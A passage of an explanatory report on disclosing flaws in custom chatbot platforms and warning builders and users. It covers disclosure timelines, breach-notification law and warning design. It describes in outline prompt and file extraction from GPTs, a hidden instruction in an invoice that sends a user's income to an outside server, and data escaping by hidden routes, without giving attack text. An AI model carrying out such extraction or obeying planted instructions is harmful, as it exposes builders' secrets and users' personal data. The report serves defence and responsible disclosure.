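The main drawback of involving a coordinator is delay. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC can decline a case, and it plans to publish the cases it accepts 45 days after its own first attempt to contact the company. A finder who waits 60 days before asking for help could therefore wait 105 days in all. Involving a coordinator may also break a bounty's confidentiality rules. In France, a 2016 law protects good-faith finders only if they report exclusively to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

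Researchers can also publish a warning that leaves out the details needed to exploit the flaw, so that people can protect themselves before it is fixed. Project Zero has been trying a limited version of this since July 2025. It lists the company, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a report about macOS Frameworks that Apple received on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

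That entry gives attackers almost no help, because macOS contains so much code, but it also gives users nothing to act on. A useful warning about a chatbot platform has to be more specific. If Shen and colleagues had told builders to switch off code execution because strangers could download their files, a capable attacker would have known where to look. If the operator denies the flaw, readers also have to take such a warning on trust.

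Publishing in full lets others check the claim. Project Zero does this when a company declines to fix a flaw. It reasons that if the company does not consider the behaviour a vulnerability, the usual restrictions on discussing it no longer apply. It says companies have assessed its reports more carefully as a result. Schwartzman, who published in 2024 after three organisations had turned him away, could have made the same argument.

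Project Zero adds that disclosing a few unrepaired flaws barely helps attackers, since turning one of its reports into a reliable attack takes considerable skill. This defence is much weaker for chatbots, because a planted instruction is ordinary text that anyone can copy. Project Zero itself expects opportunistic attackers to wait for flaws that need little extra work. In 2026, someone called Chaotic Eclipse published unrepaired flaws in Microsoft's products, and Microsoft complained that the details gave attackers a "road map", according to CPO Magazine. Microsoft has an obvious interest in controlling when flaws are published, but the risk it describes is real.

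For most chatbot flaws, a finder can publish the cause, the likely harm and the precautions when the deadline passes, but withhold the attack text. If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy mainly keeps the victims uninformed, so the finder should publish a warning within days.

### When one flaw affects several platforms

Longpre and colleagues found that recipients rarely pass reports on, so the finder should contact every operator known to be affected, all on the same day and with the same publication date. Anthropic explicitly allows finders to report similar flaws to other organisations. OpenAI's 2024 rules contain no such exception, so it is safer to test each platform separately and send each operator only the results for its own platform.

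The first operator to fix a shared flaw may expose the others. When a company releases a fixed version of its software, attackers can compare it with the old one to find the flaw, and Silvanovich recommends assuming that they can exploit it immediately. A hosted platform's code stays private, so its fix reveals less, but anyone can still see a new approval dialog or a change to a public software library.

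It's usually better for each operator to make its repair as soon as it can and keep the explanation vague until the common publication date. Holding a repair until the other operators are ready would leave the faster operator's users exposed to a known flaw in order to protect other people from a possible attack, and the slowest company would control the date. A flaw in a shared library is harder to handle, because a public repair could expose every platform that has not yet installed it. The maintainers may need to give the main platforms the repair privately first.

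Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. Project Zero usually shares a report only with the maker responsible, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC shares more widely, and sometimes informs companies whose products are not vulnerable if it trusts them and they can help. A finder could first notify the companies whose platforms were vulnerable in their tests, then let CERT/CC decide whom else to tell.

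### Notifying builders

Builders can cancel a leaked key without waiting for the operator, but only if they know about the leak. Yang and colleagues wrote to 368 builders who had provided contact information. Many of those who replied were surprised, because they had thought users couldn't access their system prompts. Some removed personal or private information from their prompts, and some, including the maker of the travel planner with the mapping key, revoked exposed credentials.

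Yang and colleagues do not report how many developers replied or changed anything, so it is unclear how often the notices worked. The notices also missed most of the affected developers. Even if each of the 368 developers notified had a different leaking chatbot, they would account for only about 35% of the 1,064 chatbots that leaked. The other developers depended on the platforms to warn them.

Confidentiality rules can prevent these notices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all restrict what finders may tell third parties, presumably including builders, before a flaw is repaired. Taken literally, the rules could bar a finder who has seen the accountant's API key from telling her until the operator agrees. In the first report, the finder should ask for permission to warn builders, or ask the operator to warn them through their accounts.

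If a key still works, waiting for that permission may cost the builder money. The finder can tell her that strangers can read the key and that she should cancel it, without explaining how the attack works. This might still break a strictly worded rule, but it reveals little about the platform and concerns her own property. The finder can wait longer to tell builders whose prompts contain nothing sensitive, but should still tell them before the public.

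### What the law requires of operators

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give notice after a personal data breach, which is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. A flaw that has exposed nobody's data is not a breach, nor is a test that reached only dummy files. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must generally tell the people affected as well. A company that only processes data for a controller must inform that controller without undue delay.

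One custom chatbot can involve two controllers. The operator is normally the controller for what the freelancer types into a personal account, while the accountant is the controller for her clients' fees, which are personal data if the clients are individuals. If the GDPR applies to her firm, a finder's message about the leaked spreadsheet may start her 72-hour deadline for notifying the data protection authority, once she has had a short time to check the message. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to authorities only for high-risk breaches, so builders should check which rule applies.

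Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software on the EU market to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. A researcher's authorised test does not count as active exploitation. HackerOne notes that manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy from December 2027.

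Whether the Act covers a hosted chatbot seems to depend on whether people use it through a website or an app. A chatbot that exists only as a website is generally outside the Act, although its operator may have to report serious incidents under another EU law, NIS2. But the Act does cover remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer is responsible for the remote software. A chatbot phone app is a software product that does little without the operator's servers. An exploited flaw in those servers is therefore probably reportable if the app relies on the affected part. Regulators may interpret the Act differently.

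The United States has no general federal law on notifying people of data breaches. Each state has its own law, which typically lists the data that triggers a notice, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The freelancer's undeclared income is personal data under the GDPR, but in many states its exposure alone might not require a notice. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, with some exceptions.

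The US Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule covers certain health apps that fall outside the medical privacy law HIPAA, and could cover some medical chatbots. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must generally disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

These notification rules would not normally require an operator to announce a flaw that it fixed before anyone misused it. The finder's account may then be the only public record, especially since OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers.

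### A timeline from report to publication

Suppose the researcher with the booby-trapped invoice reports it to operator A. The events below are invented, but the waiting times follow the policies described above.

| Date | What happens | What she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 December 2026 | She reports that text hidden in an invoice can send a user's income to an outside server | She uses A's security email address, gives up any bounty and proposes to publish on 18 January, 45 days later |
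| Wednesday 9 December | Three working days have passed without a reply | She resends the report through A's web form and keeps the same date |
| Monday 21 December | A is still silent after 17 days | She asks CERT/CC for help; it accepts, contacts A that day and plans to publish on 4 February |
| Wednesday 6 January 2027 | A reproduces the attack and traces the fault to a public library that operator B also uses | She asks CERT/CC to tell B and the library's maintainers immediately, with the same date |
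| Wednesday 20 January | A blocks the attack for all its users | She retests it on A's website and apps, and withholds the details because B is still vulnerable |
| Thursday 4 February | B has no repair but commits to one by 18 February | She and CERT/CC publish a warning that B's builders should switch off web search, without naming the library or giving the attack text |
| Thursday 18 February | B releases its repair, and the attack fails when she retests it | She publishes the cause and her results, but no ready-made attack |

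The hardest decision is whether to publish the warning on 4 February, two weeks before B's repair is due. Attackers could learn from it that B has an unrepaired flaw involving web search, so some finders would stay silent until 18 February. She publishes because builders can remove the danger themselves with one switch, and because attackers may already have noticed A's repair. The case for waiting would be stronger if the only precaution were to stop using B. If B had offered no repair date, she would have published the cause on 4 February too, since there would be no repair to wait for.

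## The case for clearer warnings to builders and users

A finder can warn builders only after discovering that their chatbots leak, and Yang and colleagues could write to at most about a third of the affected builders. An operator could warn every builder before they upload any files. OpenAI began doing so within days of launching GPTs, but its current help pages barely mention the risk.

### What OpenAI has told builders

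The week GPTs launched, the news site The Decoder reported that users could download a builder's files just by asking the chatbot for them (*OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files*, 2023). The salary analysis company Levels.fyi had uploaded a spreadsheet of pay at technology companies so that its chatbot could draw charts, and users could download the whole spreadsheet. The reporter tried this on their own chatbot and got the file with one request.

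That was on 10 November 2023. By 14 November, OpenAI had not answered The Decoder's questions, but builders who uploaded a file now saw a warning. It began "Conversations with your GPT may include file contents" and added that files could be downloaded when code execution was on. Builders could see from this which setting made the risk worse. But the warning didn't cover the system prompt or specify who could download the files, so a builder might have assumed that only she could download them.

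The warning also presented the download as normal behaviour. OpenAI seems to have changed its mind later, because it was blocking direct downloads by the time Shen and colleagues ran their tests.

OpenAI's current guide, *Creating and editing GPTs*, suggests that builders upload documentation, guides, handbooks or "internal content". It advises them to choose files that are mostly text, to put rules in the instructions rather than in files, and to test the result. It does not mention that a stranger might extract the files. The editor may still show a warning, but builders who plan their chatbots from the guide will have chosen their files before they see it.

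OpenAI's guidance on sharing could also mislead builders. In most of the tests on public GPTs, strangers could get the instructions by asking for them. However, *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists what the public may see of a published GPT, including its name, description, capabilities and ratings, and leaves out instructions and files. OpenAI also distinguishes permission to chat with a GPT from permission to view its settings, and does not offer the second for public GPTs. A builder could reasonably conclude that strangers cannot read her instructions.

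The guidance on plugins has the same gap. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* advises creators to review and test a plugin before sharing it, but does not explain whether people who install it can read the instructions and files inside. This matters now because builders may be able to move their published instructions and knowledge files into plugins. If the accountant migrates her tax chatbot without checking its files, the fee spreadsheet may move with it.

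OpenAI warns people who install others' work more clearly than it warns those who create it. *Skills in ChatGPT* tells users to review any skill from an outside source before uploading it, and cautions that OpenAI's automatic scan "should not replace your own review". This is good advice because a skill can contain code. But creators get no similar advice about what recipients might take from them, even though a workspace's administrators can download the skills created there.

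### What builders understand

Shortly before OpenAI opened its GPT Store, Alex Polyakov, who runs the security firm Adversa AI, told Gizmodo that most people building GPTs were "not really aware about security". He described them as ordinary people who probably trusted OpenAI to keep their data safe. Polyakov had made a GPT built for Shopify's app store reveal its source material by repeatedly asking about its documents. Gizmodo concluded that builders should not upload sensitive data.

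Polyakov was giving his impression, and his company's business is finding such weaknesses. *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* (Ma, Maidhof and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from interviews with 23 people in June and July 2024. Seventeen had some experience of building chatbots, including nine who made them for the public.

Some of these builders understood the risk very well. One said he knew many ways to breach GPTs and could sometimes read the attached files and rebuild the chatbot himself. Twelve of the 17 kept private any chatbots containing knowledge they didn't want to share. For example, one man published his chatbots about business software but not the one that wrote stories about his family tree. Another builder switched off code execution to protect his material.

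Builders who knew about the risk did not always choose a defence that worked. A man who had made more than 200 GPTs ended each one's instructions with several sentences telling it to rebuff anyone who asked how it was made. These sentences probably protected him less than he thought, since about 52% of the prompts that leaked in the study by Yang and colleagues contained a defensive instruction.

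The typical builder probably knows less than the people in these interviews. Ma and colleagues recruited partly through technology forums and excluded anyone who failed a basic test about GPTs. By contrast, many of the builders who replied to Yang and colleagues were surprised that users could reach their system prompts.

Neither study can show what share of builders are unaware of the risk, and there is little other research. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of people who use ChatGPT at work, notes that researchers have rarely examined how people's understanding of these tools affects their attitudes to privacy.

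### Why builders need to know

The simplest argument for a warning is that people cannot accept a risk they don't know about. The accountant might happily publish her chatbot knowing that competitors can read its rule about discussing only income tax. Other builders have spent weeks refining their instructions and would keep them private if they knew. The operator can judge far better than either how often prompts leak, and can warn them with little effort.

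Even if the accountant understands the risk perfectly, she can't accept it on behalf of the clients in her fee spreadsheet. They aren't involved with the platform, so no warning there will reach them, and they depend on her to leave the file out. The risk to them is a stronger reason to warn her than the risk to her own work, and it means the warning should lead her to remove the data, not just to acknowledge the danger.

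Builders also get bad advice from elsewhere. Yu and colleagues argued for openness about these flaws partly because people overestimated defensive instructions, and cited a Twitter post recommending them to everyone publishing custom GPTs. The Decoder suggested such instructions too, but said it would not count on them and that the only sure protection was not to upload the file. A builder who trusts a defensive instruction might upload something she would otherwise have left out, and so be less safe than she would be without the instruction. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but an operator could prevent some of it by stating plainly that these instructions often fail.

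### What users can check for themselves

Users have a different problem, because the builder may be the attacker. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (2024), an early analysis of threats to custom GPTs, gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that offers to check tax forms but alters the user's Social Security number and secretly sends the data elsewhere. Users could not easily spot such a chatbot, because the instructions that would expose it are hidden. Many builders want their prompts kept secret, but that secrecy also protects dishonest builders. And since OpenAI does not let the public view a GPT's settings, an honest builder cannot use them to prove that her chatbot is safe.

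Some users rely on popularity instead. One person interviewed by Ma and colleagues looked at reviews and chose GPTs with more than 1,000 conversations. Popularity may show that a chatbot is useful, but it is weak evidence of security. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that even top-rated GPTs had vulnerability rates of up to 99.25%. Those tests measured how well chatbots resisted attacks by users, so they don't show whether the builders were honest.

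Another possible source of information is the privacy policy that a builder must link to for each public action. Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, checked how much these policies disclose. They collected data on 343,122 GPTs, found 8,192 with actions, and could analyse 5,286 of those. Each action's definition lists the data items it can send, such as an email address or a preferred time. They labelled 775 of these items by hand and used them to train a program that classified all 44,102 items.

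About 35% of the items could carry personal or sensitive information, but only 15% of the corresponding policies fully disclosed this. The 35% figure describes what the actions were set up to send, not what they sent. Some actions asked for the user's whole message, which could contain anything.

Interviews by Ma and colleagues suggest one reason the policies are so poor. One builder learned that he needed a privacy policy only when he was creating an action, and then had ChatGPT write it. Another copied a standard policy from a tool he used to earn money from his chatbots. In *GPTs in ChatGPT*, OpenAI advises users to "only use GPTs with APIs or apps that you trust", but users have little to base that trust on.

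Users both overestimate and underestimate who can get their data. Seven of the 23 people interviewed wrongly believed that builders could read conversations with a basic GPT, one with no outside connections. Three feared that a builder or outside company could get the password they used to log in to a connected service. Another participant assumed that an academic search chatbot would send out only an article's title and summary, even if he had accidentally typed in his name. But the builder decides what data an action requests, and the model searches the user's message for anything that seems to fit.

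A larger survey of chatbot users supports the same conclusion. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that most did not know how chatbot companies used their data or that they could opt out. Users said they removed sensitive details from their prompts, but some still shared passwords. The survey covered chatbots in general, so it probably understates the confusion about custom ones, which involve more parties.

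### The approval dialog

The most specific warning that a user gets is the dialog that appears before an action sends data out. It works in four steps:

1. The model decides during the conversation that an action would help, such as booking an appointment with the accountant.
2. It picks out the details that the action's definition asks for.
3. ChatGPT pauses and shows the user where the data will go and what it will send.
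4. The user allows the transfer once, allows all such transfers by that GPT, or declines.

A dialog like this can work well. One builder told Ma and colleagues that he had asked a stranger's GPT for something simple and immediately got a request involving an outside website. He hadn't expected this from that chatbot, so he closed it. Five participants in all said they watched such requests closely.

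The dialog can also fail in ordinary ways. A user who chooses to allow all future transfers won't see the later ones. One participant clicked by mistake while making an event invitation and was confused when the chatbot opened her calendar. The dialog also can't show what the outside company will do with the data.

Users can no longer assume that a permission dialog will always appear. Ma and colleagues wrote, based on OpenAI's documentation and their own test chatbots, that every action needed the user's permission. OpenAI now tells users that ChatGPT "may" ask, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of action, and its *Connected apps in ChatGPT* uses the same word for apps. ChatGPT's behaviour may have changed, or OpenAI may just be describing it more carefully. Either way, data may have left the platform even if no dialog appeared.

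The dialog gives no protection if data leaves by a route that the operator did not foresee. ChatGPT shows it when the model uses a feature that OpenAI designed for sending data out. A program that sends data out of the code workspace another way does not trigger the dialog. That is how the "personal doctor" chatbot built by Check Point Research could send out a patient's details without asking.

The dialog may even make a hidden leak harder to suspect, because people who are used to approving each transfer will assume that no data has been sent when no dialog appears. The only precaution that works against an unknown route is to keep the data out of the chat, and 15 of the 23 people interviewed said they already limited what they shared. That is harder with a tax chatbot, because the freelancer has to give it his income to get any use from it, but he can still leave out his name and account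 numbers.

Users are unlikely to learn this caution from experience. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), people watched AI agents carry out tasks on websites and apps, some of which contained privacy or security attacks. For all six types of attack, participants were about as willing to hand over such tasks afterwards as before. The researchers suggest that participants may not have recognised the attacks. Custom chatbots differ from these agents, but a leak through a hidden route would be at least as hard to notice.

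### Blame, alarm and help for attackers

Critics can object that warnings let operators shift the blame to builders. The history of GPTs gives this some support. OpenAI had a warning in place within four days of The Decoder's report, but Shen and colleagues could still extract files from most of the chatbots they tested with code execution on. Adding a warning to an upload screen is much easier than fixing how a platform handles files, and an operator that has added one may feel less pressure to fix the underlying problem.

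But Ma and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms already make builders and users responsible for some aspects of security. The people they interviewed disagreed about who should be responsible. Six saw protecting privacy as OpenAI's job, while three thought builders should protect their users. One builder complained that OpenAI took "zero responsibility" for protecting chatbots, but he also felt no responsibility for his own users' privacy while he was giving his chatbot away. If OpenAI doesn't warn them, builders remain responsible but don't know what they need to do.

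A fair division of responsibility would follow what each party can control. Once the accountant has been clearly warned, she is responsible for deciding whether to upload her clients' fees. But she isn't responsible if OpenAI's servers send file names to strangers' browsers, because she can't stop that. An operator should therefore never treat a warning as a reason to reject a report of a flaw that only the operator can fix.

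Warnings may also scare people away from harmless chatbots. Most chatbots that leak expose little of value, and only 1.6% of the leaking prompts that Yang and colleagues collected contained access secrets. Ogundoyin and colleagues' finding that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection could easily make people think that just as many are dangerous to use. That would be unfair to honest builders, especially little-known ones.

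An operator can avoid much of this by warning only the people whom a risk affects. About 24% of the GPTs in the store's 2024 listings had knowledge files, so only their builders would need a warning about files. Only about 2.4% of the GPTs that Carrillo and colleagues collected had actions, so few chatbots would need a notice about sending data to outside services. Neither notice would cover hidden routes like the one in the "personal doctor" case, which did not need an action.

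Accurate information can also reassure people. In the interviews by Ma and colleagues, several people who had built chatbots were less worried about using other people's because they knew builders couldn't read conversations with a basic GPT. Operators should be careful about offering this reassurance, since a malicious builder may find a way around the restriction.

People seem more likely to ignore a warning than to panic over it. Seven of the people interviewed accepted the risks in return for a useful service, and often skipped privacy documents. *Chat First, Worry Later* describes a similar pattern, the privacy paradox, in which people say they are very concerned about privacy but don't act that way. This is a reason to keep warnings few and specific, but also not to treat them as a substitute for fixing the flaws.

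The last objection, that a warning teaches attackers what to try, is weak for prompt and file leakage because attackers need little help with either. The Decoder found users describing the download method on social media in the week GPTs launched, and plain requests for the instructions later worked on nearly all the GPTs that Wei and colleagues tested. Yu and colleagues cited existing public awareness of the flaws as a reason for publishing their results. An attacker would learn less from a notice that strangers may be able to read uploaded files than from any of these sources. The notice might prompt a few curious users to try, but they would find nothing sensitive if builders had followed the advice.

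The objection is much stronger for a flaw that is still secret and unrepaired. If OpenAI had told users in January 2026 that data could escape through domain name lookups, it would have shown attackers a route that was still open. But it could have advised people to remove their names from medical documents before uploading them to a stranger's chatbot. That would have protected patients without revealing anything about the flaw.

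## Writing a warning and testing whether it works

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether OpenAI's 2023 upload warning changed what builders uploaded. The closest evidence comes from web browsers, which have shown security warnings to millions of people and recorded how they responded.

### What browser warnings achieved

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed about 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through 7.2% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23.2% of Chrome's. Certificate warnings appear when a browser can't confirm that a connection is private and leads to the right site. People clicked through these far more often, 33.0% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

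Part of the gap may come from repetition. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Certificate warnings are also often false alarms from badly configured sites, whereas malware warnings are almost always right. Chrome users ignored the most common certificate error 81.8% of the time, but ignored expired certificates, a rarer error, only 57.4% of the time.

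Google later tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. For *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to different designs and recorded over 4,000 warnings for each. With the old warning, people turned back 30.9% of the time. With simpler wording in the old layout, they turned back 32.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same simpler wording in a new layout raised the rate to 58.3%. The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving the page and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

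The layout led more people to heed the warning but did little to improve their understanding of it. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked which might result from ignoring the warning, malware or a hacker reading the user's email. With the new wording, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, up from 37.7%, but random guessing would have scored 50%.

This is a bigger problem for builders than for people browsing the web. A browser user can be safe without understanding the threat, because leaving the page takes one click. The accountant has to open her spreadsheet and work out which columns are confidential. But a builder choosing files has more time to read than Chrome's users, half of whom decided within 2.1 seconds. Clearer wording could therefore matter more for builders than it did in Chrome, but this is an untested guess.

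### How quickly people stop noticing

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In the brain-imaging study *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that visual processing dropped sharply by the second viewing.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured how people's behaviour changed as they saw repeated warnings. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from a store the researchers had secretly built. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging their credit card. The share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% among students who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those whose warning kept changing its appearance. Attention partly recovered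 after a day without warnings.

These students saw fewer than five warnings a day. A GPT can hold 20 files, so a platform that warned about each one could show a builder 20 warnings in one sitting, more than these students saw in four days.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who get used to ordinary notifications pay less attention to security warnings, unless the warnings look different or require a different response. One way to make warnings different is to slow people down. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested dialogs that highlighted the most important fact or briefly blocked the risky choice. Felt and colleagues report that these small hurdles improved people's decisions about installing software.

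### Permission requests from AI agents

Recent experiments with AI agents come closer to custom chatbots, although they study people approving an agent's actions, not builders choosing files. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. There were four kinds of prompt, with 20 people seeing each:

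| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People clearly made fewer mistakes when prompts gave more information, but the last improvement could be due to chance. The median decision time also rose, from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds with the stated consequence.

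In practice, people probably catch far fewer dangerous requests than these volunteers did, because dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using its programming agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, but the decline over a session matches the research on habituation.

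People who tire of approval prompts may switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 incident reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had not made the command's effect clear.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether letting people set rules in advance is a good alternative to having them approve each action. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, while those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

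The rules did little because 81% of them were "ask me", which postponed the decision. When the agent then asked, participants in the rules group approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan assigned some participants to the rules group without randomisation, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, a platform shouldn't assume that a builder who chooses "remind me before publishing" will remove anything when the reminder comes.

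### When to warn and what to name

This evidence favours a few warnings, each at a point where the builder can still change something. There are three such points for a custom chatbot:

- **Upload.** The builder has the file in front of her and can easily swap it for a cleaned copy. One warning should cover all the files she selects together.
- **Publication.** Files that were safe in a private draft become exposed when she shares the chatbot. The platform should list them by name and ask her to confirm the list, because she may have uploaded some of them weeks earlier.
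- **Switching on a tool.** If the chatbot already holds files, turning on code execution could let strangers download the originals. A chatbot without files doesn't need this warning.

After that, the platform should not warn the builder again until the risk changes, for example when the builder adds a file to a published chatbot or makes a private one public. OpenAI has stopped most people from creating GPTs, so its warnings would now belong on the screens for sharing plugins and for moving an old GPT's files into a plugin.

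Each warning should name the data at risk, the people who could get it and what the builder should do. OpenAI's 2023 warning, which said that conversations "may include file contents" and that code execution made files downloadable, covered only the data. A better version might be:

> Once you share this chatbot, anyone who uses it may be able to read or copy this file. Telling the chatbot to keep the file secret often fails. Before you upload it, remove passwords, client details and anything else you would not publish.

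The new text includes "anyone who uses it" because the 2023 warning left out who could get the file. "Once you share this chatbot" keeps the warning accurate for people building something private. Details about code execution belong beside the switch that controls it. The new text leaves them out because a builder who had switched it off might wrongly think her file was safe.

The warning includes the second sentence because so many builders rely on defensive instructions. The third gives her an action to take and uses examples instead of the vague word "data". Examples have limits, however. Chrome's new warning listed "passwords, messages, or credit cards", and most people in the survey still misjudged which data was at risk. If the platform can detect what is in the file, the warning could be more specific, for example by telling the accountant that her spreadsheet seems to contain 40 people's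 names.

New wording alone barely changed behaviour in Chrome, so the buttons need to change too. "Choose another file" should be the prominent button and "Upload anyway" a plain link. The link should stay visible, because many files are harmless and Felt and colleagues worried that some people would not find a hidden option. The system prompt needs its own short notice beside the box where the builder types it.

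### Protection that needs no attention

Some measures work even if the builder reads nothing.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for credentials | Publishing a password or key in a recognisable format | Unusual passwords, client names, fees |
| Testing for leaks before publication | A false belief that the chatbot can keep secrets | Attacks outside the test; later changes of model |
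| Code execution off by default | Downloads of original files from the code workspace | Files that the chatbot quotes in conversation |
| Keeping secrets out of the model's text | A key leaking through anything the chatbot writes | Misuse of the service that the key unlocks |

A credential scanner searches for known formats, such as a company's standard prefix followed by a fixed number of characters, and for strings too random to be ordinary words. If it finds a match in a file or system prompt, the platform can refuse to publish the chatbot until the builder removes it. A scanner that blocks more secrets also tends to raise more false alarms. Yan found this trade-off in a model that sorted software tools by their possible consequences. It missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but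 raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

In a leak test, the platform would send the finished chatbot known extraction requests and compare its replies with the real instructions and files. Requiring every chatbot to pass would be impractical, because about nine in ten would fail. The platform could instead show the chatbot's creator what the test had just extracted. An accountant, for example, might see a line from her own fee spreadsheet, which would be harder to dismiss as someone else's problem than a general warning. The platform should not call a chatbot secure just because it passes.

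Switching code execution off by default, as OpenAI once did for new GPTs, protects people who never think about the setting. But a builder whose chatbot needs code execution to draw charts will switch it back on. People readily undo inconvenient safeguards. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its programming agent started in a mode that skips permission checks.

The most reliable way to protect a key is never to show it to the model. If the accountant's chatbot books appointments through an outside service, the model can write the request and the platform's ordinary software can add the key from a separate store before sending it. An attacker can't get the model to reveal a key it never received, though they might still get it to make bookings. The same approach could work for her fees if the service verified the client's identity and returned only that client's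 fee. It can't protect her guide to deductible expenses, because the model has to read the guide to answer questions.

The example below shows how a warning and a scanner might combine. It starts with 1,000 leaking chatbots, 16 of which hold credentials, based on the 1.6% that Yang and colleagues found. The 40% and 90% figures are assumptions.

| Protection | Calculation | Chatbots still exposing credentials |
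|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A warning that 40% of builders heed | 16 × 0.6 = 9.6 | About 10 |
| A scanner that catches 90% | 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 | About 2 |
| Both, acting independently | 16 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.96 | About 1 |

The effects of the warning and the scanner may not be independent. If the builders who ignore warnings are also the ones whose oddly formatted passwords the scanner misses, the warning protects none of their chatbots, and about two remain exposed.

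The warning therefore adds little to a good scanner for credentials, but it matters more for material that a scanner can't easily recognise. At the rate Yang and colleagues found, about 47 of the 1,000 chatbots would expose text from private documents. If 40% of those builders heeded a warning, the number would drop to about 28. An operator that can implement only one measure for keys should build the scanner, but it still needs the warning for everything else.

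### Lockdown Mode and risk labels

OpenAI already combines a warning with a restriction in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for keeping sensitive data inside ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, according to its announcement, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. In June, it began extending the setting to smaller businesses and personal accounts, including free ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*.

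On an eligible personal account, the user turns it on in the security settings and can turn it off for a single chat. In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns it to people through a role. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what changes:

- Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages.
- Deep research and agent mode stop working.
- ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis.
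- Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor can't connect to the internet.

File uploads, memory and conversation sharing still work when the setting is on. In managed workspaces, any apps that the administrator allows also still work. A malicious instruction in an uploaded invoice can therefore still make an answer wrong, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't leak. Check Point found one way to bypass the setting, which OpenAI blocked in September.

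The main strength of this approach is that ordinary software enforces most of the limits, and an attacker can't get around those limits by prompting the model. Willison praises it for that reason, but adds that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attackers. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

Lockdown Mode could help the freelancer, whose income figures an attacker might try to send elsewhere. It doesn't help the accountant, because a stranger who asks her chatbot for the fee spreadsheet gets it in the chat. OpenAI's help page doesn't cover how the mode treats a custom chatbot's actions, so the freelancer shouldn't assume that it blocks them.

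OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels at the same time. They appear beside a few features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex, and users don't have to opt in to see them. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the setting that gives the assistant internet access, with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. The same screen lets users restrict that access to chosen websites, so they can act on the warning where they read it.

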